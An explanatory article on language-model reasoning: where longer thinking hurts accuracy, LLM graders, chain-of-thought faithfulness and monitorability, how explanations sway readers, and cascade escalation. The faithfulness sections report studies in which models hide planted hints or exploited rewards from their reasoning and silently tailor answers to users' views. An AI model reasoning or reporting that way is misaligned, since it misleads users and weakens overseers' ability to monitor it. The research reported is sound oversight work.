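The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, across studies, accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks, and then falls. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* credits to Wu and colleagues, is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 2% chance of an error that the model never corrects, ten steps will all be right 82% of the time, but fifty steps only 36%. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each one easier, which helps until the accumulated errors outweigh the benefit. A stronger model can take larger steps, so its accuracy peaks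 with shorter reasoning.

### Graders that explain themselves first

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and many ask it to explain its view before giving a score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this practice with GPT-4o and three small models on a scale from 1 to 9. A grader gives each score a probability, so the developer can take the most likely score or average all nine, weighted by their probabilities.

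Suppose a grader gives one reply to a support ticket a 60% chance of deserving a score of 7 and a 40% chance of deserving an 8. It gives another reply a 60% chance of deserving a 7 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the average is 7.4 for the first reply and 6.6 for the second, so the grader prefers the first. If the grader writes an explanation before scoring, it may give 7 a 99% chance for both replies, which nearly eliminates the difference between the averages.

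Wang and colleagues found that explanations narrowed the spread of scores in every setting they reported. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on a set of human preferences, the standard deviation of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. With average scores, graders agreed with people more often without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. On the same set, leaving out the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

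Explanations mostly helped small graders when they had to say which of two answers was better. Without explanations, one grader's accuracy on this task fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Comparing two texts was probably too hard for it without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning outweighed the lost information.

Some of the loss comes from relying on only one explanation. Averaging the scores from several separately written explanations should recover part of the original spread, but it takes several times as much computation.

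*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) later found that using the whole distribution of scores usually beat taking a single score, although it combined several graders and didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did isolate that effect by having small Qwen3 models choose between two answers with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most in math and coding, where a grader has to check the work. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes hurt, and in some of the failures it had introduced irrelevant considerations. The study measured only the final choice, so its results don't show whether reasoning still narrows the distribution of scores.

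### Which effects have shrunk in newer models?

It isn't clear whether anyone has rerun the six psychology tasks or the fruit-counting questions on current models, so the evidence on those models comes from other tests. *SyntaxBench* (2026) also uses strings of letters, but with rules the model knows, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Qwen3.6-27B did better with its thinking mode off when it had one worked example, and thinking hurt it on palindromes. Gemma4-31B nearly always got four tasks right with or without thinking. Those scores had little room to rise, but thinking could have lowered them and made almost no difference.

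Results on common-sense questions are also mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant when a literal reading was misleading. On some trick questions about physics and wording, it led them to abandon a correct first answer.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) asked models to predict how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. It also increased the variance of Gemma 4's predictions from 0.83 to 0.93 times that of the real answers. This is compatible with the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found in graders, because they measured a grader's uncertainty about a single score, and a model can become more certain of each prediction while its predictions differ more from one another.

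Reasoning seems to have stopped making answers worse on simple text tasks in some newer models, but not all. When models grade answers, the harm from reasoning was already small in GPT-4o. There is much less evidence on whether current models still lose accuracy when they describe faces, learn exceptions or reason about problems that contain distractions. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

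### Telling a bias from noise

If reasoning only adds random errors, different attempts should produce different wrong answers, and a majority vote should remove many of the mistakes. A bias pushes most attempts toward the same wrong answer, so voting corrects few of them. In He's study of counter-intuitive policies, taking the majority answer from ten attempts barely helped, which suggests a bias.

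If reasoning shifts attention to whatever is easy to describe, the harm should depend on whether the deciding feature is easy to describe. In the face task, all the candidates had the same hair, eye color and other listed attributes, so describing these couldn't separate them. If one candidate had different hair, the harm should disappear, but it would remain if reasoning simply added random errors. Similarly, putting something into words doesn't impair people's memory for things that are easy to verbalize, such as a spoken statement. GPT-4o's score of eight vehicles out of ten also fits, because it matches the accuracy of the simple rule, and there is no reason to expect that match from random mistakes.

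An early mistake can also shape the rest of the reasoning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model formed a strong belief while thinking, wrote a search query to confirm it, and missed the answer. With thinking off, the model wrote a neutral query and found the answer on its first attempt. To test for this anchoring, a researcher could write several different first steps and have the model continue from each one many times. If the first step matters, answers that start from the same step should agree with each other more than with answers that start from different steps. Random errors later in the reasoning would not produce this pattern.

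The grade predictions are the best evidence that reasoning gives irrelevant details more weight. Opus 4's predictions became less closely linked to study and more closely linked to sleep and stress. Random errors would have weakened the link with every habit.

It is harder to tell when reasoning has removed uncertainty that was justified. Random errors would widen the spread of a grader's scores, so they don't explain a narrower spread, but good reasoning also narrows it by making the grader more certain. One warning sign is a spread that shrinks while accuracy stays the same or falls. Another is a grader that reasons through the same item several times and ends up nearly certain of a different score each time.

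### A theory about questions without settled answers

Bogdan (2026) proposes in *Free Energy Heuristics* that whether reasoning helps depends only on how sure a model can be that its evidence is reliable. In Bogdan's example, a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with the same medical outlook, a young single parent and an older doctor. In three steps of reasoning, a model may identify the conflict between principles and reach a position. By fifteen, it may be drifting between principles, with no way to check which of its arguments are sound.

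In this theory, each new consideration gives the model information about the world, but also commits it more firmly to a view of how far its existing beliefs can be trusted. Bogdan combines these two effects in a quantity called *expected free energy*, which the best policy minimizes. Bogdan proves that if the model's beliefs about its own reliability allow for extreme values, the best policy stops after a limited number of strong considerations. Under a further condition, it makes the same choices as "take the best", a rule of thumb studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that ignores most of the available information.

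The prediction is that longer reasoning will lower accuracy on questions of this kind but not on questions with definite answers. In simplified form, Bogdan's statistical test is

$$\eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{steps} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{regime} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{steps} \times \text{regime}),$$

where $\eta$ is higher when a correct answer is more likely, and "regime" marks the uncertain questions. An extra step changes $\eta$ by $\beta_1$ on ordinary questions and by $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ on uncertain ones. The theory needs $\beta_3$ to be negative, and Bogdan registered in advance that a clearly positive value would refute it.

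Seven models answered 45 questions at five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited, giving 7,875 responses. Bogdan estimates that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), and found no such drop on the comparison questions. The analysis used the assigned length of reasoning because a model may write more when it is already struggling with a question, which could make length itself look harmful. The effect was clear in the capable medium and large models. It was in the same direction but less clear in two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

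The experiment supports the prediction better than it supports the explanation. Bogdan sorted the questions by type, and types such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas differ from the comparison questions in more than the reliability of the evidence. Accuracy on a dilemma also depends on the standard used to score it. Bogdan has a more direct measure, based partly on how much a model's answers vary when someone rewords a question or asks it again. A stronger test would check whether that measure predicts which questions within a single type get worse answers with longer reasoning.

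## Does a written explanation make an answer more trustworthy?

A written explanation makes an answer more trustworthy if readers can check it, as they can check a calculation or a proof. It also helps if the model needed to write the steps to reach the answer, because the steps must then contain some of the reasoning that produced it. Many explanations meet neither condition. They can sound reasonable even when the model reached the answer some other way, and in experiments, longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

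### People often misreport their own reasons

Researchers asked 52 passersby in a store which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) used this result and many others to argue that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments.

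They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and the person typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

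Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain themselves by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, so their explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life. The people in these experiments also explained themselves afterward, and someone who talks through a problem while solving it has less to reconstruct.

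### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, could add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Its developer, Anthropic, traced how it did this by finding patterns of activity inside the network that stand for particular concepts and following their effects on one another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths. One estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit. Together, a total in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95.

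When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Like the people who chose stockings, it gave a plausible account that didn't match what had happened.

The steps a model writes before its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal activity that matched a step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. If the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

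A reader who saw only the text could easily have found all of these chains convincing. But the tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Tracing also took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words, so it was impractical as a routine check.

### Ways to test an explanation

Most researchers therefore test explanations by changing the input or the written steps and seeing how the answer changes, if at all. Davies and Bearman (2026) say in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no single test is enough, because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways.

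| What the tester does | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a hint and checks whether the chain mentions it when the answer changes | The chain left out something that affected the answer | Whether other influences are missing |
| Cuts the chain short or inserts a mistake | The answer depends on the written steps | Whether the steps leave anything out |
| Rewords the chain but keeps its meaning | The exact wording carried hidden information | Whether the ordinary meaning is a truthful account |
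| Uses the explanation to predict answers to similar questions | The explanation reveals something about how the model decides | Which internal process produced the answer |

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the planted hint a standard test in 2023. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons. As with the stockings, position had influenced the choice and the explanations didn't mention it.

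In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Within one family of models, dependence was highest in a mid-sized model and lower in larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the test on other families and found that the measure closely tracked accuracy. Lower dependence in a larger model may therefore show only that the question was easy, rather than that the model is less faithful, because a capable model can often answer an easy question with or without the steps.

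### How often models mention a planted hint

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint, and both models usually failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

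Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used per token predicted it poorly.

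How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

These percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% using a method that began by searching for telltale words, but 53.9% when a language model judged whether the chain relied on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more obvious hints, a broader definition and possible changes to the model, so it isn't evidence that models have become more truthful.

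People who see only the final answer learn even less. A word search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains but none of its answers.

Hints can also reach a model less directly, for example through a user's old emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board was voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model had information about the user's political views. The researchers checked whether the model stated in its chain of thought that it was tailoring its answer to those views, a stricter standard than mentioning them.

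Every model met this standard less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the user's views from raw material than when a summary stated them. Warning the model that someone would monitor its reasoning didn't reliably help. A support agent that reads a customer's past messages could therefore tailor its answers to that customer without saying so in its reasoning.

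Most of the evidence about the strongest models comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought, and its reasoning less faithful in some scenarios. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though the scores are improving in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so their results don't show whose models are the most faithful.

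### Missing reasons and false reasons

A chain that leaves out a hint may still be truthful about other influences on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They ran other tests on chains from three small models, using only chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they made a model unlearn individual steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one Llama model, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half the chains they could examine this way.

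The models also got repeated attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains of thought. A 13% chance per chain would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.89), so it is little help to someone who reads only one explanation. The other two models stayed below 50% after 16 attempts, and extra attempts hardly helped with two less conversational kinds of hint.

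Whether an omission from an explanation matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A support manager may be satisfied with reasons that are true but incomplete, but for an auditor checking for bias, leaving out an influence is as harmful as denying it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary prompts without planted hints, though at fairly low rates. For example, a model might say yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations, and give a reasonable-sounding argument each time.

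### When the model needs the steps

If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, it has to do some of the computation in its chain of thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether this makes the chain more informative. Researchers gave models math problems that the models couldn't solve on their own, with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

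Some clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle asks for the original length of a piece of pasta after a donkey eats 3 inches and leaves 8. The length is 11 inches, so the clue gives 15. A model that needs written steps to work that out will leave some of them in its chain of thought.

In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps, the researchers found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly lacked both the working and any mention of the clue. This standard is looser than the usual hint test, because a model could pass by showing the working without saying where the numbers came from. Under the stricter standard, models often failed even with complex clues. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues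 they would otherwise often have ignored.

An incomplete chain can still reveal that something is wrong. METR had another model read the chains without seeing the clues, and it detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 answers used a clue, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 376, so roughly four in five flags would be false alarms.

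Newer models show a similar difference between easy and hard hints. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When given a simple hint toward a wrong answer, every model chose that answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. The increase was 3 percentage points in the most open models and 38 in GPT-5.5. When the hint required calculation, the increase was at most 5 points.

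However, models differ in which hints they need written steps to use. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they could have used the hint silently, and Dhoot warns that future training could remove this habit. The 2025 results may therefore be a poor guide to Astra, which can solve much harder problems without writing anything down.

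### Using an explanation to predict other answers

A truthful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease and gives his age as the reason. If age was really the reason, the model should be more likely to change its answer for a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

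$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains in the study ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

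But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was that it takes no active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the principle it had given implied that it would not.

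A related test is to ask the model what change to the input would reverse its answer, then make that change and see whether the answer reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models passed more often, and that the success rate rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the proprietary models they tested, so whether larger models do better seems to depend on the kind of explanation. For the refund ticket, a company could ask which sentence would have turned the message into a refund request, add it, and see whether the model's judgment changes.

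### Explanations that readers can check

An explanation can misdescribe how a model reached an answer and still justify that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't carry the 1, but anyone who follows the schoolbook method it described will get 95. Likewise, if every step of a proof follows from the ones before it, the conclusion is sound regardless of whether a mathematician or a model wrote it, or how they came up with it. Whether the explanation matches the model's actual method still matters for other questions, such as whether that method will work on the next problem.

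A check is useful only if wrong answers are less likely to pass it than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 calculations right, and a reader's check passes all 80 correct answers but only two of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 82 answers that pass, 80 are right, or about 98%. But if the model writes equally convincing explanations for all 100 answers, an answer with a convincing explanation still has only an 80% chance of being right.

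In some systems, the written steps produce the answer. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into program code and the computer runs the code to get the result. For the customer who canceled five seats, the program would calculate the $66.67 refund. The reader can trust the arithmetic, but still has to check that the customer canceled five seats. The method also doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

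Many explanations mix facts that a reader can check with judgments that they can't. A model might call an email phishing because it sounds urgent and comes from an unfamiliar sender. Both may be true, but so they are of plenty of legitimate emails, and the reader can't tell whether the model gave these facts the right weight. The explanation would be much more useful if it pointed out that a link labeled with a bank's name leads to a different website. The reader can confirm that in seconds, and it is much stronger evidence of fraud.

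### What explanations do to readers

Readers often can't judge an answer from its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its internal probabilities. The questions covered exam subjects and trivia, and most participants had no special knowledge of the topics.

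The researchers compared people's estimates for right and wrong answers. Given one of each, a person reading the model's ordinary explanations would give the right answer the higher estimate only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the model already had were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they were much better for identifying errors than its written explanations.

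A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations, where they scored 54%, than with bare statements, where they scored 57%.

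Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help people estimate its accuracy more closely. The researchers selected the responses in which the model wrote "I am not sure" when it gave its answer a low probability and "I am sure" when it gave a high one. But people's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because a non-expert who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which other answer is right.

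The study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all long out of date. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Newer models get fewer such questions wrong, but nothing in the study suggests that readers have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied both how people use a model's answers and how confident they feel. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response also listed sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

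Explanations can also reduce over-reliance if they make answers easy enough to check, rather than merely adding detail. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people working on hard mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made checking the suggested route much quicker than solving the maze alone.

### A good track record or a readable model?

Scholars disagree about whether good results alone can justify trusting a system that nobody understands. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted good results as sufficient. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because evidence showed that it was effective. They have also used treatments that were useless or harmful because the theories behind them were convincing. London would therefore require careful testing of a diagnostic model's accuracy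 before requiring an explanation.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021. They start from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Evidence that a medical model is reliable would include tests of the software, its performance under varied conditions, its past record and the judgment of experts. They add that a reliable diagnosis doesn't settle what a doctor should do, because that also depends on the patient's values.

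In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She objects to adding explanations to an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offenses, which predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula.

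A case from the 1990s supports Rudin. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them intensive treatment. Using the rule to send them home could have killed them. A neural network was more accurate on the records, but the team decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

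More testing on the same records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the rule made the predictions more accurate. London could reply that the records were the wrong test, and that a trial in which the model guided treatment would have shown the harm. But that trial would have harmed patients, and a doctor could see the danger by reading the rule.

However, reading the rules helps only if the reader can tell which ones are wrong. The neonatal nurses used some signs of infection that were the opposite of those in adults. A reviewer who knew only the adult signs might have removed valid rules from a model of the nurses' judgment and made it worse. A surprising rule could be a mistake or a discovery, so it needs testing.

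Rudin's claim about accuracy is also strongest for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offenses. A support ticket has no such columns until somebody creates them. A company could create them by having a fast model answer small questions, such as whether the customer mentions a purchase, and then use a readable rule to decide what to do with the answers. The small judgments would still be opaque, but staff could test each one separately and see how the rule combined them.

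A chain of thought satisfies neither side, because it isn't a record of past accuracy and, unlike a list of rules, it isn't the calculation itself. Yet researchers often treat it as a way to make a model interpretable. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this claim in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

A track record is easiest to establish for frequent decisions whose mistakes do little harm. If a model makes no serious errors in 300 independent cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A company that routes tickets can collect that many in weeks, but a hospital may never see enough cases of a rare disease.

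A well-established error rate may not help a person whose data is wrong. Rudin describes cases where a typing error in someone's criminal history could have changed their risk score. If the model is a short list of rules, that person can see which entry mattered and ask for a correction. With an opaque model, the entry can still be corrected and the score recalculated, but only if the person gets to see the data and knows to look for a mistake.

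## When should a fast answer be passed to slower reasoning or to a person?

A fast answer is worth escalating if a mistake would be serious enough, and the slower route is likely enough to correct it, to justify the extra work. That depends on how well the slower route does on doubtful cases, which are harder than average. In tests from 2026, systems that escalated only their doubtful cases usually matched the slower model's accuracy at between a third and three-quarters of its price, but seldom beat it by much. These systems can't catch mistakes that the fast model makes with high confidence, so some cases should go to a person regardless of the model's confidence.

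### Weighing an error against a second look

Let *p* be the chance that the fast answer is right on this case and *q* the chance that the slow answer would be. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *c* the extra cost of the slow route, including any delay. Accepting the fast answer costs *L*(1 − *p*) on average, and escalating costs *c* + *L*(1 − *q*). Escalation is therefore cheaper when

$$L(1-p) > c + L(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad L\,(q-p) > c.$$

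Dividing by *L* gives a threshold of *q* − *c*/*L*, and escalation is worthwhile when *p* is below it. Suppose a support worker checks tickets for $0.50 each and gets 97% of them right.

| Cost of an error | Escalate if the fast answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.96 |
| $5 | 0.87 |
| $0.50 | Never |

In the last row the check costs as much as the mistake, so it can't pay even if the fast answer is certainly wrong.

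C. K. Chow published a similar rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to declining, whatever happens to the case afterward, and withholds an answer when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. This is the rule above with *q* set to 1. For the $50 error, the threshold would rise from 0.96 to 0.99, so a company that assumed its reviewers never err would send them too many cases.

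One kind of error can also do more harm than another. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) studied systems that check whether a document supports a chatbot's claim. Rejecting a supported claim leads to a retry or an unnecessary warning, while approving an unsupported one presents a falsehood to the user as verified. A company could therefore require more confidence to approve a claim than to reject it.

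### Test the slow route on the doubtful cases

The slow route's overall accuracy is the wrong value for *q*, because cases where one model has low confidence tend to be hard for other models too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev and GPT-6 Astra as judges on the same 4,850 items. Some items involved choosing the better of two answers, and others involved checking whether an answer fitted the evidence supplied. Astra was right on 90.0% of all the items but on only 75.0% of the 1,106 where Jev's confidence was below 0.9.

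The table groups the items by Jev's confidence. The middle row follows from the published figures for the groups around it. The last column uses an assumed cost of one cent per call to Astra, roughly the cost in the study.

| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev right | Astra right | Escalation pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55.1% | 69.6% | 7 cents |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 892 | about 71% | about 76% | about 18 cents |
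| 0.9 or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% | Never pays |

Jev was right on 67.7% of the items with confidence below 0.9. Using Astra's overall accuracy of 90.0% as *q* would have predicted a gain of 22 points on these items, three times the real gain of 7. Even the correct average hides a difference, because an error must be much more serious to justify escalating an item between 0.6 and 0.9 than to justify escalating one of the least certain items. It is therefore better to estimate the gain separately for each band of confidence.

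*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated marking, gives two conditions for escalation to help. The small model must do worse on the cases it escalates than on those it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the escalated cases. The second condition held in every model family tested. Google's pair of models cut costs by 81% but was less accurate overall than the large model alone. The study links this shortfall to the small model's poor calibration.

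### A worked example with bank queries

A two-stage system could use Jev's more confident answers to the bank customers' queries in Banking77 and pass the other queries to slower reasoning or a person. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, Jev was right on 79.7% of all the queries and 96.3% of the half it was more confident about, so it was right on 63.1% of the other half (2 × 79.7 − 96.3). Out of 1,000 queries, it would make about 18.5 mistakes in the confident half and 184.5 in the doubtful half, which has 91% of the errors.

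Suppose staff can check queries for $0.50 each, and they get right 90% of the doubtful half and 98% of the confident half. Jev's own fee is a few cents per 1,000 queries, so the table excludes it.

| Policy for 1,000 queries | Errors | Total cost if an error costs $5 | Total cost if an error costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every fast answer | 203 | $1,015 | $203 |
| Check the doubtful half | 68.5 | $592.50 | $318.50 |
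| Check everything | 60 | $800 | $560 |

If an error costs $5, the company should check only the doubtful half, because checking the other half would cost another $250 and remove only 8.5 more errors. If an error costs $1, it should accept all the fast answers. The even split is arbitrary, and a company with its own data would adjust the threshold until the errors avoided by checking the last queries it escalated saved just enough to cover the cost of checking them.

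A reasoning model would be a poor substitute for the staff here, because reasoning only slightly raised accuracy on such queries in Rafe and Das's tests. A small classifier trained on labeled examples did much better than Jev, so a company with enough labels might not need Jev for this task.

The slower method has to supply what the fast answer lacked. Step-by-step reasoning helps if the case needs calculation, as with the refund for five canceled seats. If the model has had too little practice with the company's categories, a trained classifier or an experienced employee is a better choice. If the customer hasn't said which payout bounced, neither a model nor a person can work it out from the ticket, so somebody has to ask.

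### What cascades have achieved

A system that tries a cheap model first and calls a costlier one only when the first is unsure is known as a *cascade*. Rafe and Das express its accuracy in terms of the first model's accuracy alone, $A_1$, the share of cases escalated, $e$, and the second model's accuracy minus the first's on the escalated cases, $\Delta$:

$$A = A_1 + e\,\Delta.$$

In the bank example, this gives 79.7 + 0.5 × 26.9, or about 93.2%. A cascade beats the second model working alone only if the first model is more accurate than the second on the cases it keeps. That is hard for the cheaper model, so most cascades save money without improving accuracy.

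| Cascade and task | Share escalated | Accuracy of cascade | Accuracy of second model alone | Cost compared with second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev to Astra, choosing the better of two answers (Li and colleagues) | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| Jev to Astra, harder pairs in a live test (same study) | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |
| Jev to Astra, checking claims (Do Rosario and Atef) | about 31% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 33% |
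| this-that-model-1.0 to Jev, 150 kinds of request (Rafe and Das) | 25% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 43% |
| this-that-model-1.0 to Gemma-4-31B, same requests (same study) | 30% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Jev to Gemma-4-31B, workflow decisions (same study) | 39% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 52% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant. The small open model in two of the rows, this-that-model-1.0, was a good first stage because it is derived from a model trained on the same collection of requests. Kev-9B, which had no such training, passed 56% of the requests to Jev. That cascade cost 8% more than using Jev for everything and was no more accurate.

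A cascade can beat both of its models if they make different mistakes. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested Jev on Indonesian regional languages with several fallback models, including IndoBERT, which can run on a laptop. On an emotion recognition test, Jev had an F1 score of 0.629 and IndoBERT 0.647. Sending Jev's least confident 30% of decisions to IndoBERT raised the score to 0.676. Eight of the study's nine cascades did at least as well as the better of their two models.

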